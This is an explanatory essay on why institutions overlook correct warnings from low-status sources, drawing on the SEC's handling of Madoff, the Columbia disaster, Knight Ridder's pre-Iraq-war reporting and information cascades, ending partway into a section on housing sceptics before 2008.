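# How institutions can surface correct minority warnings from low-status sources

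## What counts as a warning lost to low status

Regulators, space agencies, newspapers and health ministries receive more warnings than they can act on, and many are wrong. Occasionally an institution sets aside a correct warning largely because it came from someone junior, someone outside the field, or a news outlet that few officials read. Research on this comes from several fields that seldom interact, including accident investigation, psychology, weather forecasting and the study of peer review.

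The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, made this mistake with Harry Markopolos. In 2005 Markopolos, a former money manager, sent the agency the latest version of a complaint it had first received in 2000. He listed about 30 red flags and called it "highly likely" that the financier Bernard Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The SEC's inspector general told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) that staff disbelieved the complaint almost immediately, rebuffed offers of more evidence and never verified Madoff's trades with an independent third party. The staff's stated reason was that Markopolos "was not an insider or an investor", according to a passage of the inspector general's report that Benefits Canada quotes. Madoff confessed in December 2008.

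Markopolos's complaint was a *minority warning*, which is a claim by few people that harm is likely, made against the prevailing judgement of an institution or field. A source's *status* is the standing it has through rank, fame, credentials or employer, regardless of its evidence. The *status discount* is how much less weight a warning gets because its source has low status, rather than because its evidence is weak.

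Low status is only part of why a warning is lost, and in real cases it is hard to separate from the other causes. The SEC also mishandled a 2003 complaint about Madoff from a respected hedge fund manager, and a review published by the SEC (2009) described the sources behind its 2004 and 2005 examinations as "highly credible". The attorney who did most of the work on the 2005 complaint had joined the agency 19 months earlier, soon after law school. Madoff's standing mattered too. Many people "just didn't believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme", Kotz said at the hearing (The Washington Times, 2009). Nobody can say how much more weight the SEC would have given the same 30 red flags from a more prominent source.

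*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on how an author's status affects peer review. It used a finance paper written jointly by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. A journal editor sent the paper to reviewers with only Smith's name on it, only Inoua's, or no name at all. Of the reviewers who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's. The anonymous version separates the penalty for obscurity, about 17 points, from the advantage of fame, about 25 points. Reviewers who saw Inoua's name also rated the conclusions as less well supported by the data, although the data were identical. However, the experiment covered only one paper in one field. The penalty was also smaller, and no longer statistically significant relative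 to fully anonymous review, when reviewers knew Inoua's name before agreeing to review, as they ordinarily would.

### Four points at which a warning can fail

A warning can fail in four ways, each of which needs its own remedy: nobody voices it, nobody passes it on, the people who receive it do not believe it, or they believe it but do not act.

The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 involved at least two of them. A piece of foam struck the left wing at launch, and Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, wanted pictures of the damage. According to The Seattle Times' *NASA vows to change its culture of silence* (2003), Rocha drafted an e-mail calling management's answer "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" but never sent it. At a meeting on 24 January, the mission manager, Linda Ham, said the strike posed no danger to the flight, asked for questions and waited three seconds.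 Rocha kept quiet, and said afterwards, "I was too low down here in the organization." The shuttle broke up on its way home, and all seven astronauts died.

Sunstein and Hastie argue in *How to defeat groupthink* (2015) that people silence themselves in groups mostly because they expect to be punished for disagreeing with the majority. Protection against reprisals helps, and so do leaders who ask for disagreement before giving their own view.

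Other people did speak up about *Columbia*, but their warning did not get through. Spaceflight Now reports that the accident board counted three separate requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities. Ham said she never learned of the requests, though The New York Times (2003) reported that she had heard somebody wanted pictures and spent much of a day asking who. In *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown*, Rocha (2011) describes a team of more than 30 engineers who could not find out which part of NASA they answered to. Rocha wonders whether a formal written request would have forced an official reply.

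The remedy for this is a *dissent channel*, a formal way for staff to take disagreements to senior officials who must consider them. NASA created several after the accident, including an appeal to its Administrator. Eight years later, Rocha thought managers were already less welcoming of dissent.

Markopolos's complaint reached the right agency in three versions, so a dissent channel would not have helped him. He needed someone competent to test his claims. Kotz's draft recommendations would have staff who know the subject review a tip before anyone drops it, interview the source in depth if the tip looks credible, and record who decided against acting and why. Red teams (groups assigned to attack an institution's own conclusion), joint studies by people who disagree, and forecasts that someone later scores also make an institution test claims it would rather dismiss.

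An institution can believe a warning and still fail to act on it. During one of the SEC's earlier examinations of Madoff, the examiners were worried enough to draft a letter asking an outside body for independent trading data. They never sent it, on the grounds that the data would take too long to review. Kotz's expert thought the reply would have exposed the fraud. The SEC lacked an *action threshold*, the probability of harm above which a given response is worth taking. An institution can set one in advance for each kind of response, low for a letter and much higher for closing a firm.

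Some warnings run into several of these obstacles. David Lochridge, director of marine operations at the submersible company OceanGate, raised safety concerns in 2018 and the company sacked him, according to BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*. Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety regulator, and OceanGate sued him. The company's *Titan* submersible imploded in June 2023, killing five people. The US Coast Guard later concluded that OceanGate had used firings and threats of firing to keep staff from voicing safety concerns, CBS News reported. Coast Guard investigators also found that the regulator had failed to follow up the complaint properly, and they called for better communication between the two agencies, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Report on Titan Cites Glaring Failures Calling Incident Preventable*.

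### Kinds of low status

Even a director like Lochridge can have low status, because status depends on who else is present. Rocha's low status came from his rank. He was his division's chief engineer for the shuttle and chaired a technical panel, but he still felt too junior to interrupt a management meeting.

Markopolos, by contrast, was an outsider, with no supervisor to appeal to and no internal channel to use. Outsiders seem to be at a disadvantage in science as well. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 leading computer science conferences and more than 21,000 articles. Newcomers to a conference were underrepresented where reviewers could see authors' names, even after allowing for the conference's size, age and reputation. This finding is consistent with the experiment with Smith and Inoua, but it is weaker evidence because it is a correlation.

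News organisations have status too. Officials and bigger papers can ignore a lesser-known outlet's stories even when its sources are good, as happened to the Knight Ridder newspapers before the Iraq war.

Being in a minority is a handicap separate from low status, and it can affect even famous people, as it did some of the economists who doubted the housing market before 2008. Sunstein and Hastie describe ten people deciding whether to launch a product, two of whom have information proving that it will fail. The group will probably go ahead, because discussion favours facts that most members already know. This can happen even when all ten have the same rank. In one murder-mystery experiment, the bias was much smaller when the group knew beforehand which member had special information about which suspect.

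Low status also does not guarantee that a warning will be ignored. Mabel Yu was a new analyst at the Vanguard Group, an investment company, when she began to doubt mortgage-backed bonds that carried the highest credit rating. According to Sunstein and Hastie, her colleagues examined her doubts carefully, and the company largely stayed out of the market for these bonds, which later collapsed.

### When discounting is reasonable

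It makes sense to give some weight to the source of a warning. Specialists generally estimate facts in their own field better than lay people do, and experience improves judgement where feedback comes quickly, as in weather forecasting. An official who has one afternoon for a hundred letters can sensibly use the writers' backgrounds to decide which to read first.

Among people who already know the field, however, standing is a poor guide to accuracy. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports on six workshops in which 123 specialists in health, ecology and biosecurity rated one another's expertise and then answered factual questions with known answers. They agreed closely about who the best experts were, sometimes after introductions of about a minute. But their ratings were only weakly related to accuracy, and the correlation was not statistically significant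 in any workshop. In five of the six, higher-rated participants did give slightly more accurate answers after discussion, and the groups of 13 to 25 could have been too small to detect a modest effect.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a similar exercise with 76 people and questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Title, employer and age made no clear difference to performance. People who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

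A source's standing carries some information, but it matters less as better information arrives. The SEC's staff had better information about Madoff. One argument against him was that he claimed to trade more options than the market could supply, which staff could check without relying on the standing of the person who made it. They even asked an outside body whether Madoff held any options on a particular date, were told that he did not, and took it no further. It was reasonable to doubt an outsider at first, but staff were wrong to let that doubt replace checks that would have taken only a few letters.

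### Misses and false alarms

An institution that takes more warnings seriously will also act on more bad ones. A *miss* is a failure to act on a danger that was real. A *false alarm* is a warning of a danger that was not real. An institution deciding what to do with a warning faces four possible outcomes:

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **The institution acts** | Hit | False alarm, with the cost of a needless response |
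| **The institution does not act** | Miss | False alarm, at little cost |

Tornado forecasting has the best records of how these errors trade off, and *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) explains the trade-off. Storms that will produce a tornado tend to show stronger evidence of one than storms that will not, but the two groups overlap. Forecasters choose a threshold and warn on every storm whose evidence is above it. *Discrimination* is how far apart the two groups are in the strength of their evidence.

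Suppose forecasters consider 1,000 storms, 100 of which will produce a tornado. The strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for the storms that will produce a tornado and another for those that won't. The centres of the curves are 1.35 standard deviations apart, which is about as good as US forecasting was around 2010. If the forecasters warn whenever the evidence passes the midpoint between the centres, they miss 25 tornadoes and issue 225 needless warnings. Raising that threshold by half a standard deviation cuts the needless warnings to 108 but increases the misses to 43, and the forecasters are no better or worse at telling the storms apart. If better instruments move the centres two standard deviations apart and the threshold returns to the midpoint, they miss 16 tornadoes and issue 143 needless warnings, fewer of both than at the start.

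Both movements have happened in US tornado warnings. From 1986 to the early 2000s, the share of tornadoes with a warning in advance rose from about a quarter to about two thirds, while the share of warnings that proved false slowly fell. Brooks and Correia attribute part of this improvement to new radar. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service found that frequent sirens had left many residents complacent, and it set out to reduce false alarms. False alarms fell from 73% of warnings in 2011 to 70% in 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Over the same years, the share of tornadoes with a warning in advance dropped from 70% to 53%. Brooks and Correia found no change in skill and attribute the drop mainly to a higher threshold for issuing warnings and partly to shorter warnings.

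It is unclear whether the trade was worth making. Brooks told MPR News for *Why are we less likely to get timely tornado warnings?* (2017) that research on "warning fatigue", the idea that false alarms teach people to ignore real ones, is often inconclusive. The service's official goals allow up to 71% of tornado warnings to be false, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025). Sheltering takes only half an hour and a missed tornado can kill, so a warning that is usually wrong can still be worth heeding. Grounding a fleet or calling off a war is far more disruptive, so the threshold for doing so should be higher.

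A status discount acts like a higher threshold that applies only to some people. Telling officials to listen to everyone would only remove the discount, which would reduce misses but increase false alarms. Replacing the discount with a competent assessment of the evidence can reduce both, because it helps officials tell correct warnings from false ones.

### Well founded, or merely right

A warning is *well founded* if the evidence available when it was given justified the response it called for. One can roughly estimate the probability of that, based partly on the *base rate*, the share of all warnings of a given kind that turn out to be correct. Madoff's guilt does not by itself show that the SEC should have believed Markopolos in 2005, because people often predict disasters and some of them will be right by luck.

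Markopolos easily passes this test. Kotz found that numerous private firms, with no legal power to demand documents, had looked at the same red flags and decided that investing with Madoff was unwise. An anonymous informant who wrote to the SEC in October 2005 was equally right about Madoff, but the passages Kotz quotes offer little evidence beyond the firm's secrecy, which justified only a few questions.

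A warning can also be well founded and turn out to be wrong. Rocha's request for pictures of *Columbia* would have been sound even if they had shown an intact wing. He wrote to managers during the flight that without pictures, the engineers' answers might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible", with no way to narrow the range.

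## Knight Ridder's Iraq reporting and the weight given to famous outlets

Before the Iraq war, the newspaper chain Knight Ridder published a correct warning that had little effect in Washington. The chain owned 31 American papers, including The Philadelphia Inquirer and The Miami Herald, but none in Washington or New York. Its Washington bureau wrote national news for all 31. From September 2002 the bureau reported that officials who knew the intelligence on Iraq's weapons thought it was thin. American troops invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

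President George W. Bush's administration warned that Iraq's weapons threatened the United States. This was a false alarm, but the vice-president and the country's most famous newspaper gave it prominence. Meanwhile, unnamed officials correctly warned, through Knight Ridder's lesser-known bureau, that the United States was heading for war on weak evidence.

### What the bureau reported, and whom it asked

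John Walcott, Knight Ridder's bureau chief, told Massing (2004), in *Now They Tell Us*, that people in the military, the intelligence agencies and the foreign service began bringing their doubts to the bureau in late summer 2002. Walcott put two experienced reporters, Jonathan Landay and Warren Strobel, on the story. On 6 September, Knight Ridder published an article by Landay headlined "Lack of hard evidence of Iraqi weapons worries top U.S. officials". Landay's sources had "detected no alarming increase" in the threat from Iraq.

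Two days later The New York Times led its front page with a story by Judith Miller and Michael Gordon. It reported that Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and that officials said Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The article noted that Iraq was not about to have a bomb, but also repeated the fear of administration "hard-liners" that the first sign of one might be a mushroom cloud. That morning Vice-President Dick Cheney and three other senior officials cited the story on television. Bush mentioned the tubes at the United Nations on 12 September.

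Knight Ridder kept reporting doubts. On the day of Bush's speech, *Experts* (2002) reported that Iraq had failed to get the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, despite what a senior official called "trying like the dickens". In early October the CIA released a public version of its new assessment of Iraq, and Landay noticed a brief mention that some experts disagreed about the tubes. He made calls until he reached a veteran of the American enrichment programme, who told him the data on the tubes were inconclusive. One expert in the resulting article thought the tubes were too narrow, and their aluminium too hard, for nuclear use. On 8 October the chain's papers ran a longer article in which military officers, intelligence professionals and diplomats accused the administration of exaggerating the threat and distorting Iraq's links to al-Qaeda.

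The bureau's choice of sources set it apart. Strobel told Ritea (2004), in *Going It Alone*, that the reporters tried to reach "people more in the bowels of government". Walcott told Farooq, in *Knight Ridder*, that higher-ranking sources are often less valuable because "their job is sales, not research". The bureau did have senior sources, as its first headline shows, but its reporters also talked to lower-ranking officials and took technical claims to people who understood the technology.

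Knight Ridder's sources were not a representative sample. In the copy of the 8 October article that Hamre (2002) posted to a mailing list, one official complains of pressure to "cook the intelligence books", a dozen others agree, and nobody the reporters interviewed disagrees. Most intelligence agencies accepted the official view of the aluminum tubes, so the reporters had evidently found the dissenters. Their article was good evidence that informed people had serious doubts, but not of how many did. The dissenters all refused to be named, for fear of retribution. Democracy Journal's *Dereliction of Duty* points out that the bureau's pre-war stories relied almost entirely on anonymous sources, which left an editor in Detroit or San Jose with little to go on except the bureau's reputation.

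### What it got right

Knight Ridder never reported that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, though admirers sometimes credit it with doing so. In his article of 6 September, Landay treated it as well known that Iraq was trying to rebuild its weapons programmes, and reported only that no new intelligence showed significant progress. The dissenters in the 8 October article all thought that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, was a threat the United States would eventually have to deal with, and none flatly opposed military action. Landay told The Huffington Post that he too had assumed Iraq had the weapons until he began reporting on them.

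Other sceptical documents of the time were similarly cautious. CBS News reported that a Pentagon intelligence paper from September 2002 offered no hard evidence of Iraqi chemical weapons but judged that Iraq "probably" had stockpiles.

Some of the claims are stronger in recollection than in the original reporting. Walcott (2023) writes in *Why The Press Failed On Iraq* that Landay's experts at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory said the tubes "could not be used to enrich uranium". The 2002 article was rightly more careful, since international inspectors later found that Iraq could have modified such tubes for centrifuges.

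The narrower claim was better. By the test in the previous section, the warning was well founded because officials doubted the evidence and the evidence was thin. Knight Ridder's articles would still have been accurate if troops had later found a hidden store of nerve gas, even though many readers would have thought them foolish.

### The dissent over the tubes

The strongest support for Knight Ridder's reporting came from the government's own centrifuge experts. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, thought the tubes were probably for ordinary artillery rockets, as Iraq claimed. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, but the CIA believed Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges.

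In October 2002 the agencies gave their joint view in a National Intelligence Estimate, a classified assessment for senior officials and Congress. According to its opening summary, "most agencies" considered the tubes compelling evidence of a revived enrichment effort. The Energy Department disagreed about the tubes in one bracketed sentence, which began by agreeing that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. INR argued at greater length, in a separate box, that the evidence did not make a compelling case. Neither disputed the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The public version, which Landay read, reduced both dissents to a remark that "some" specialists thought the tubes were probably for conventional weapons.

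In its 2004 report on pre-war intelligence, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the information available at the time indicated that the tubes were for rockets. It also criticised the public version of the estimate for not naming the dissenting agencies, which were widely regarded as the leading experts on the disputed questions. In a phrase like "most agencies", an agency with centrifuge engineers counts the same as one without. "Some specialists" is even less informative, because it could refer to the country's best centrifuge engineers or to staff from an unrelated office. Later reforms of intelligence analysis tried to correct this.

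Newspaper readers also got a simplified picture of the debate. David Albright, a physicist and former weapons inspector who believed that Iraq had banned weapons, told Miller at length about the experts' doubts. On 13 September the Times mentioned the debate in the sixth paragraph of an article, then reported that "other, more senior, officials" considered the doubts a minority view. One of them called the disagreement "a footnote, not a split". According to Massing, Albright knew that many of the technical experts did not support the CIA. The article gave more weight to the senior officials, although seniority was a poor guide to expertise on centrifuges.

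However, the CIA also had expert support, from Army intelligence analysts who specialised in conventional weapons and said the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. A presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman found in 2005 that these analysts had been wrong. INR had relied on the Energy Department's engineers, so the two dissents contained only one independent technical judgement. An official reading the estimate in October 2002 could reasonably have been unsure about the tubes, but not certain, as Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, seemed to be when she called them "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs".

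Inspectors could also check what the tubes were for. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and those from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited rocket factories, studied samples of the tubes and interviewed the Iraqis involved. On 9 January 2003, ten weeks before the invasion, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that the tubes appeared "consistent with reverse engineering of rockets" and were "not directly suitable" for centrifuges. The administration went on citing the tubes even though it now had the kind of independent check that the SEC never made on Madoff.

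### How the reports fared

Knight Ridder's bureau could not count on even the chain's own papers to run its stories, because it had no power to tell them what to print and some preferred Times copy. Walcott told Farooq about a meeting where the editor of a prominent paper in the chain said of a Times story, "We have to run that." Another editor had local reporters check the bureau's work because the Times and The Washington Post were not reporting what it was.

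*Online Appendix*, by Feldman, Huddy and Marcus, lists news stories from September and October 2002 that show these choices. On 5 October, after the CIA released its public assessment, The Miami Herald ran the headline "Experts Dispute CIA Appraisal of Hussein Arsenal", while the Detroit Free Press, also a Knight Ridder paper, ran "U.S. Says Iraq Is Hiding Weapons". Three days later the Miami and Philadelphia papers ran the article on officials' misgivings. The list has no such article for Detroit, but it covers only stories that mention the tubes or al-Qaeda, and Detroit may have run others. Clark Hoyt, the bureau's top editor, told Ritea that the chain's papers gave the stories more prominence over time.

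The reporting also reached readers outside the chain. According to Layton's *White Knights* (2006), more than 400 other papers subscribed to the wire service that distributed the bureau's work. The Houston Chronicle, which Knight Ridder did not own, published the 8 October article, and a day later the national radio program Fresh Air broadcast an interview, *Journalist Jonathan Landay* (2002). Some of the articles appeared in the Early Bird, a digest of national security news that the Pentagon sent around the government each morning. By mid-October several big papers had run articles on the same discontent.

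The reporting made little difference to policy. Congress authorised the war that month, and Strobel told Farooq he would be "forever disappointed" that the reporting had not prompted a real debate in Congress. Walcott recalls that the administration generally ignored the articles because disputing them would have drawn attention to them.

Knight Ridder's articles may have influenced some readers. Feldman and his co-authors surveyed Americans in the autumn of 2002 and found that Democrats and independents who regularly read a newspaper were substantially more opposed to the war than equally knowledgeable ones who relied on television. The researchers attributed much of this difference to local papers, especially Knight Ridder's. In a review of their book, *Going to War in Iraq*, Klotz notes that they could not tie anyone's opinion to a particular outlet. People who choose newspapers may also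 differ from people who choose television in ways the survey did not measure.

### Many stories, few sources

Knight Ridder looked so isolated partly because the other side seemed to have so much evidence. Much of that evidence was *false corroboration*, in which several reports appear to confirm one another but rely on the same source.

The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group led by Ahmed Chalabi, wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam, and it supplied journalists with defectors. Landay and Wells later revealed in *Iraqi exiles gave false information to media* that in June 2002 the group sent a Senate committee a list of 108 news articles based on its information. Six defectors were behind all 108, according to the radio programme On the Media. CIA and FBI officers had interviewed several of them and dismissed them as unreliable, exaggerating or coached. The articles appeared in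 the Times, the Post, papers in Britain and Australia, and several Knight Ridder papers, and news agencies spread them further. Many of the articles warned readers that nobody had independently verified the claims.

Suppose a source is right 70% of the time, and an editor at first thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. One source supporting the claim raises the probability to 70%. A second, independent source raises it to 84%, and six independent sources would raise it above 99%. But if all six are repeating one person's story, it should stay at 70%. An editor who counts those articles as separate evidence will be far too confident, and so will one who counts defectors coached by the same group.

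Reporters who tried to check a claim could make the same mistake. Walcott writes that Chalabi's group often gave the same information to the Pentagon and to the press. A journalist who heard something from an exile and then "confirmed" it with a Pentagon official still had only one source. Something similar happened with the tubes story when Cheney and Rice discussed on television a report that administration officials had given the Times. Gordon insists that the story was not a deliberate leak and that it took a lot of checking. Even so, a viewer that Sunday might well have thought that the newspaper and the vice-president were confirming each other. In Utah, the Deseret News ran almost the same text under the headline *U.S. says Saddam's closing in on N-arms*.

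Chalabi was responsible for only part of this. Massing checked Miller's front-page stories that used defectors and found that only one of the defectors had come through Chalabi. Intelligence agencies had problems with their sources too. The Robb-Silberman commission found that nearly all the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile germ laboratories came from a single defector, code-named Curveball. It found no sign that Chalabi's group was directing Curveball, and judged that the group's sources had little effect on the agencies' assessments overall. The commission also criticised the president's daily intelligence briefings for overstating the case through striking headlines and repetition.

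### How a wrong herd forms

Newspapers can also all make the same mistake when each has evidence of its own. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, describes how this can happen. In an *information cascade*, people act one after another, and at some point it becomes sensible for each person to copy those before them and ignore their own evidence.

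Suppose newspapers decide in turn whether to report that Iraq has restarted its nuclear programme. Each has evidence that points to the truth 70% of the time, independently of the rest. Each can see what earlier papers printed, but not their evidence.

The first paper follows its own evidence. If the second paper's evidence agrees, it prints the same thing. If it disagrees, the evidence is tied one to one, and the second paper follows its own. Either way, anyone watching can work out what the second paper's evidence was.

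If the first two newspapers agreed, the third prints what they printed whatever its own evidence shows, because that evidence can't outweigh theirs. The fourth knows this, so it learns nothing from the third's choice and also follows the first two, as does every newspaper after it. If the first two disagreed, their reports cancel out and the third has only its own evidence to go on, as the first did.

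| First two papers | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | Everyone else copies the truth |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | Everyone else copies the error |
| They disagree | 0.42 | The next two papers start again |

A herd starts only when a pair agrees, which happens with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The chance that the herd is wrong is 0.09/0.58, or about 16%. If 21 papers each printed what their own evidence suggested, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time. Readers of those 21 papers would see disagreement but be better informed than readers of a unanimous press.

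This gets worse when the first paper to publish is famous. Suppose the other papers believe it is even slightly more reliable than they are. If the second paper's evidence conflicts with the famous paper's, the second paper no longer sees a tie. It defers, so a herd starts with the first story. If the famous paper's evidence on this subject is really no better than anyone else's, the herd is wrong 30% of the time, nearly double the earlier figure.

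Some of what happened before the war resembles a cascade. Knight Ridder's editors had evidence from their own bureau but still checked what the Times had. Landay told Farooq that he sometimes woke at night thinking, "Why isn't anyone else reporting what we're reporting?" That question is reasonable but misleading in a cascade, because the silence of papers that are following each other is weak evidence about the facts.

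But the model doesn't explain everything. Its herds are fragile because they rest on very little evidence, so good new public information should break them up. ElBaradei's report in January 2003 was such information, but the Times put its main article about it on page A10. Gordon pointed out, in a reply to Massing in The New York Review of Books, that a front-page article had also mentioned the finding about the tubes. Papers in the model are also limited to the evidence they are given, while real papers could have called Oak Ridge to get more.

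### What a famous name adds

Controlled experiments confirm that people judge the same material differently when the name on it changes. For *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. Some students were told that an article about antihistamines came from a medical journal, and others that it came from a popular picture magazine. When students trusted the source, a net 23% moved towards the article's opinion, compared with about 7% when they did not. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument without connecting it to its source.

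The experiment by Huber and colleagues on a finance paper, described in the previous section, is stronger evidence because its subjects were specialists doing their ordinary work. When the paper carried a novice's name instead of a Nobel laureate's, reviewers were much more likely to reject it, and researchers were less willing to review it at all. The journal invited more than 3,300 researchers, and about 39% of those who saw the laureate's name agreed to review the paper, compared with 31% of those who saw no name and 29% of those who saw the novice's. Fewer people may likewise be willing to read a warning from an obscure source, and those who do may judge it more harshly. This is one argument for having officials first read a report without its author's name.

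The reviewers could read the whole paper, but an editor comparing a Knight Ridder article with a Times article had two sets of anonymous officials and could not question either, so the outlet's name probably counted for more. This is a guess, because nobody has run the experiment with editors and intelligence stories. The reviewers also did not have to worry about offending the White House, so their behaviour shows the effect status can have without the political pressure that was heavy in Washington in 2002.

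### Status, or pressure and access?

Many journalists who covered the period blame politics more than snobbery. A former CBS correspondent told Poynter's *When the press amplified false claims about Iraq* (2025) that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, reporters who pressed officials too hard risked looking unpatriotic. Post reporter Dana Priest told Massing that the paper's critical articles brought "tons of hate mail and threats". The administration rewarded friendly reporters with leaks and interviews and shut out others. On this view, the Times and the Post had more valuable access to lose than Knight Ridder, which was also writing for readers in some 30 military communities whose relatives would do the fighting.

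If pressure was the main cause, sceptical articles in famous papers should also have received little attention, and most did. The Post's Joby Warrick reported experts' doubts about the tubes in September 2002, on page A18. Walter Pincus, a veteran investigative reporter at the same paper, wrote in March 2003 that the agencies could not specify what weapons Iraq had or where they were. His editors were not interested until Bob Woodward, the paper's most famous reporter, intervened, and then they put the article on page A17. The Post's later review of its coverage, reposted as *WP prewar reporting on Iraq* (2006), includes the admission "We didn't pay enough attention to the minority."

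The same reporters got more prominent placement once the politics changed. In June and July 2003, articles on Iraq intelligence by Pincus, Priest and their colleague Dana Milbank appeared on the Post's front page 21 times, according to The Nation's *The Postwar Post*. These well-known staff reporters' standing had hardly changed in three months, so low status can't explain why the Post had buried their earlier work. Political pressure may not account for the whole difference, because the evidence had also changed after troops searched Iraq and found no weapons of mass destruction.

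Knight Ridder's sources described intense pressure on analysts to support the White House. Two official inquiries, by the Senate committee and the Robb-Silberman commission, found no evidence that pressure had made analysts change their judgements, although the commission thought the atmosphere had discouraged scepticism. The sources may still have been right, because analysts can feel pressure without giving in to it. Neither inquiry settled how politicians had used the intelligence.

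An outlet's status better explains the behaviour of people who had little access to protect. Local editors in the Knight Ridder chain had no seat on the vice-president's plane to lose. Some no doubt worried about angry readers and advertisers, but the reason they gave for passing over the bureau's articles was that the Times and the Post didn't have the same stories.

Big national outlets were still neglecting Knight Ridder's reporting in 2005, by which time the press was criticising the administration freely. That September, after Hurricane Katrina, Knight Ridder reported that much of the blame for the slow federal response lay with Michael Chertoff, the secretary of homeland security, and not with the emergency agency's head, who had resigned. Layton found that the big outlets largely ignored this for nearly five months, then treated it as news when government investigators and a House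 committee reached much the same conclusion. Criticising the administration over Katrina took no special courage, so fear is a poor explanation for this neglect.

Limited reach is a better explanation. Knight Ridder had no paper that politicians and television producers in Washington or New York read each morning, and a story can fail because the right people never see it. But this only partly explains what happened to the Iraq articles, since the Pentagon's digest and the national radio interview gave them some exposure. Strobel told Rieder (2004), in *Toothless Watchdogs*, that "the intelligentsia and the political process don't key off of our stories" as they do with stories from the Times, CBS News or the Post.

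Pressure and access probably explain most of what the famous papers did, and status explains more of why other editors followed them. Access and status also reinforced each other, because access gave the Times senior sources, and their rank made its stories harder to doubt. It's hard to say what would have happened if the Times had published Landay's 6 September article under its own name. The nearest equivalent came on 24 October, two weeks after Congress authorised the war, when the Times reported on its front page that the Pentagon had set up a unit to search for intelligence supporting the case for war, and that some analysts were worried.

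## Housing sceptics before 2008 and the problem of timing

Low status explains less about the 2008 financial crisis, because several people who warned of trouble were famous or powerful. American house prices peaked in 2006 and fell about 30% over the next three years. Borrowers defaulted, bonds backed by their mortgages lost value, and the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 spread the damage around the world. Those who had seen part of this coming included a well-known Yale professor, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, America's central bank) and the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and is supposed to warn governments of dangers.

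The sceptics gave different warnings. Some thought houses were too expensive, one thought lenders were abusing poor borrowers, and one thought banks and investment funds were taking hidden risks. Any of these claims could have been true without the others, so each needed its own evidence.

### House prices were too high

Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a small Washington think tank, gave one of the earliest warnings. In *The Run-Up in Home Prices* (2002), Baker compared the cost of buying a home with the cost of renting one. The two usually move together, because buyers and tenants are both paying for somewhere to live. But since 1995, house prices had risen nearly 30% more than inflation, and rents less than 10% more. Similar gaps had opened in the late 1970s and late 1980s, then closed as prices fell back relative to rents. A record share of rental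 homes stood empty, so rents were unlikely to catch up. Baker concluded that people were buying because they expected prices to keep rising, and that this could not last.

He predicted that prices would fall 22% if the whole gap between prices and rents closed, or 11% if half of it did. He also expected a surge in defaults that "could place serious stress on the financial system". He was much less accurate about timing. He thought price growth would probably slow "in the months ahead" and prices would start falling some months later, but they rose for four more years.

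Robert Shiller of Yale had a bigger audience, having warned about the stock market shortly before it crashed in 2000. He and Karl Case surveyed recent home buyers in four areas in 1988 and again in 2003. Shiller wrote for Project Syndicate that excitement passed on by word of mouth had driven many purchases in the 1980s boom, which ended with steep price falls in many coastal cities. *Reasonable People Did Disagree*, by the Federal Reserve economists Gerardi, Foote and Willen, summarises the 2003 survey, in which buyers in the San Francisco area expected prices to rise by an average of 15.7% a year for ten years, which would more than quadruple them. Some buyers may not have understood compound growth, but their expectations were still unreasonably high.

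Case and Shiller cautiously concluded that house prices had kept in line with incomes in most states and that only some cities showed "elements of a speculative bubble". Shiller was blunter by 2005, when he told Barron's that the boom felt like the stock market mania of 1999.

The investors John Paulson and Paolo Pellegrini used a simpler argument. House prices had risen 1.4% a year faster than inflation from 1975 to 2000, then more than 7% a year faster until 2005. They calculated that prices would have to fall almost 40% to return to the old trend, and decided that this was bound to happen eventually. (Those two growth rates alone imply a fall of about a quarter.) In 2006 they bet heavily against subprime mortgages, loans to people with poor credit records, and made a fortune.

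### Abusive loans and hidden risks

Edward Gramlich, a governor of the Federal Reserve until 2005, worried about predatory lending, in which lenders push unsuitable or deceptive loans on people who don't understand them. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, ignored his warnings, according to *Subprime Mortgages* (2008), an admiring blog post about Gramlich's book on the subject. But Gramlich was not calling for an end to subprime lending, which he still described in *Booms and busts* (2007) as a promising development, despite its problems, because it had let poor and minority families borrow.

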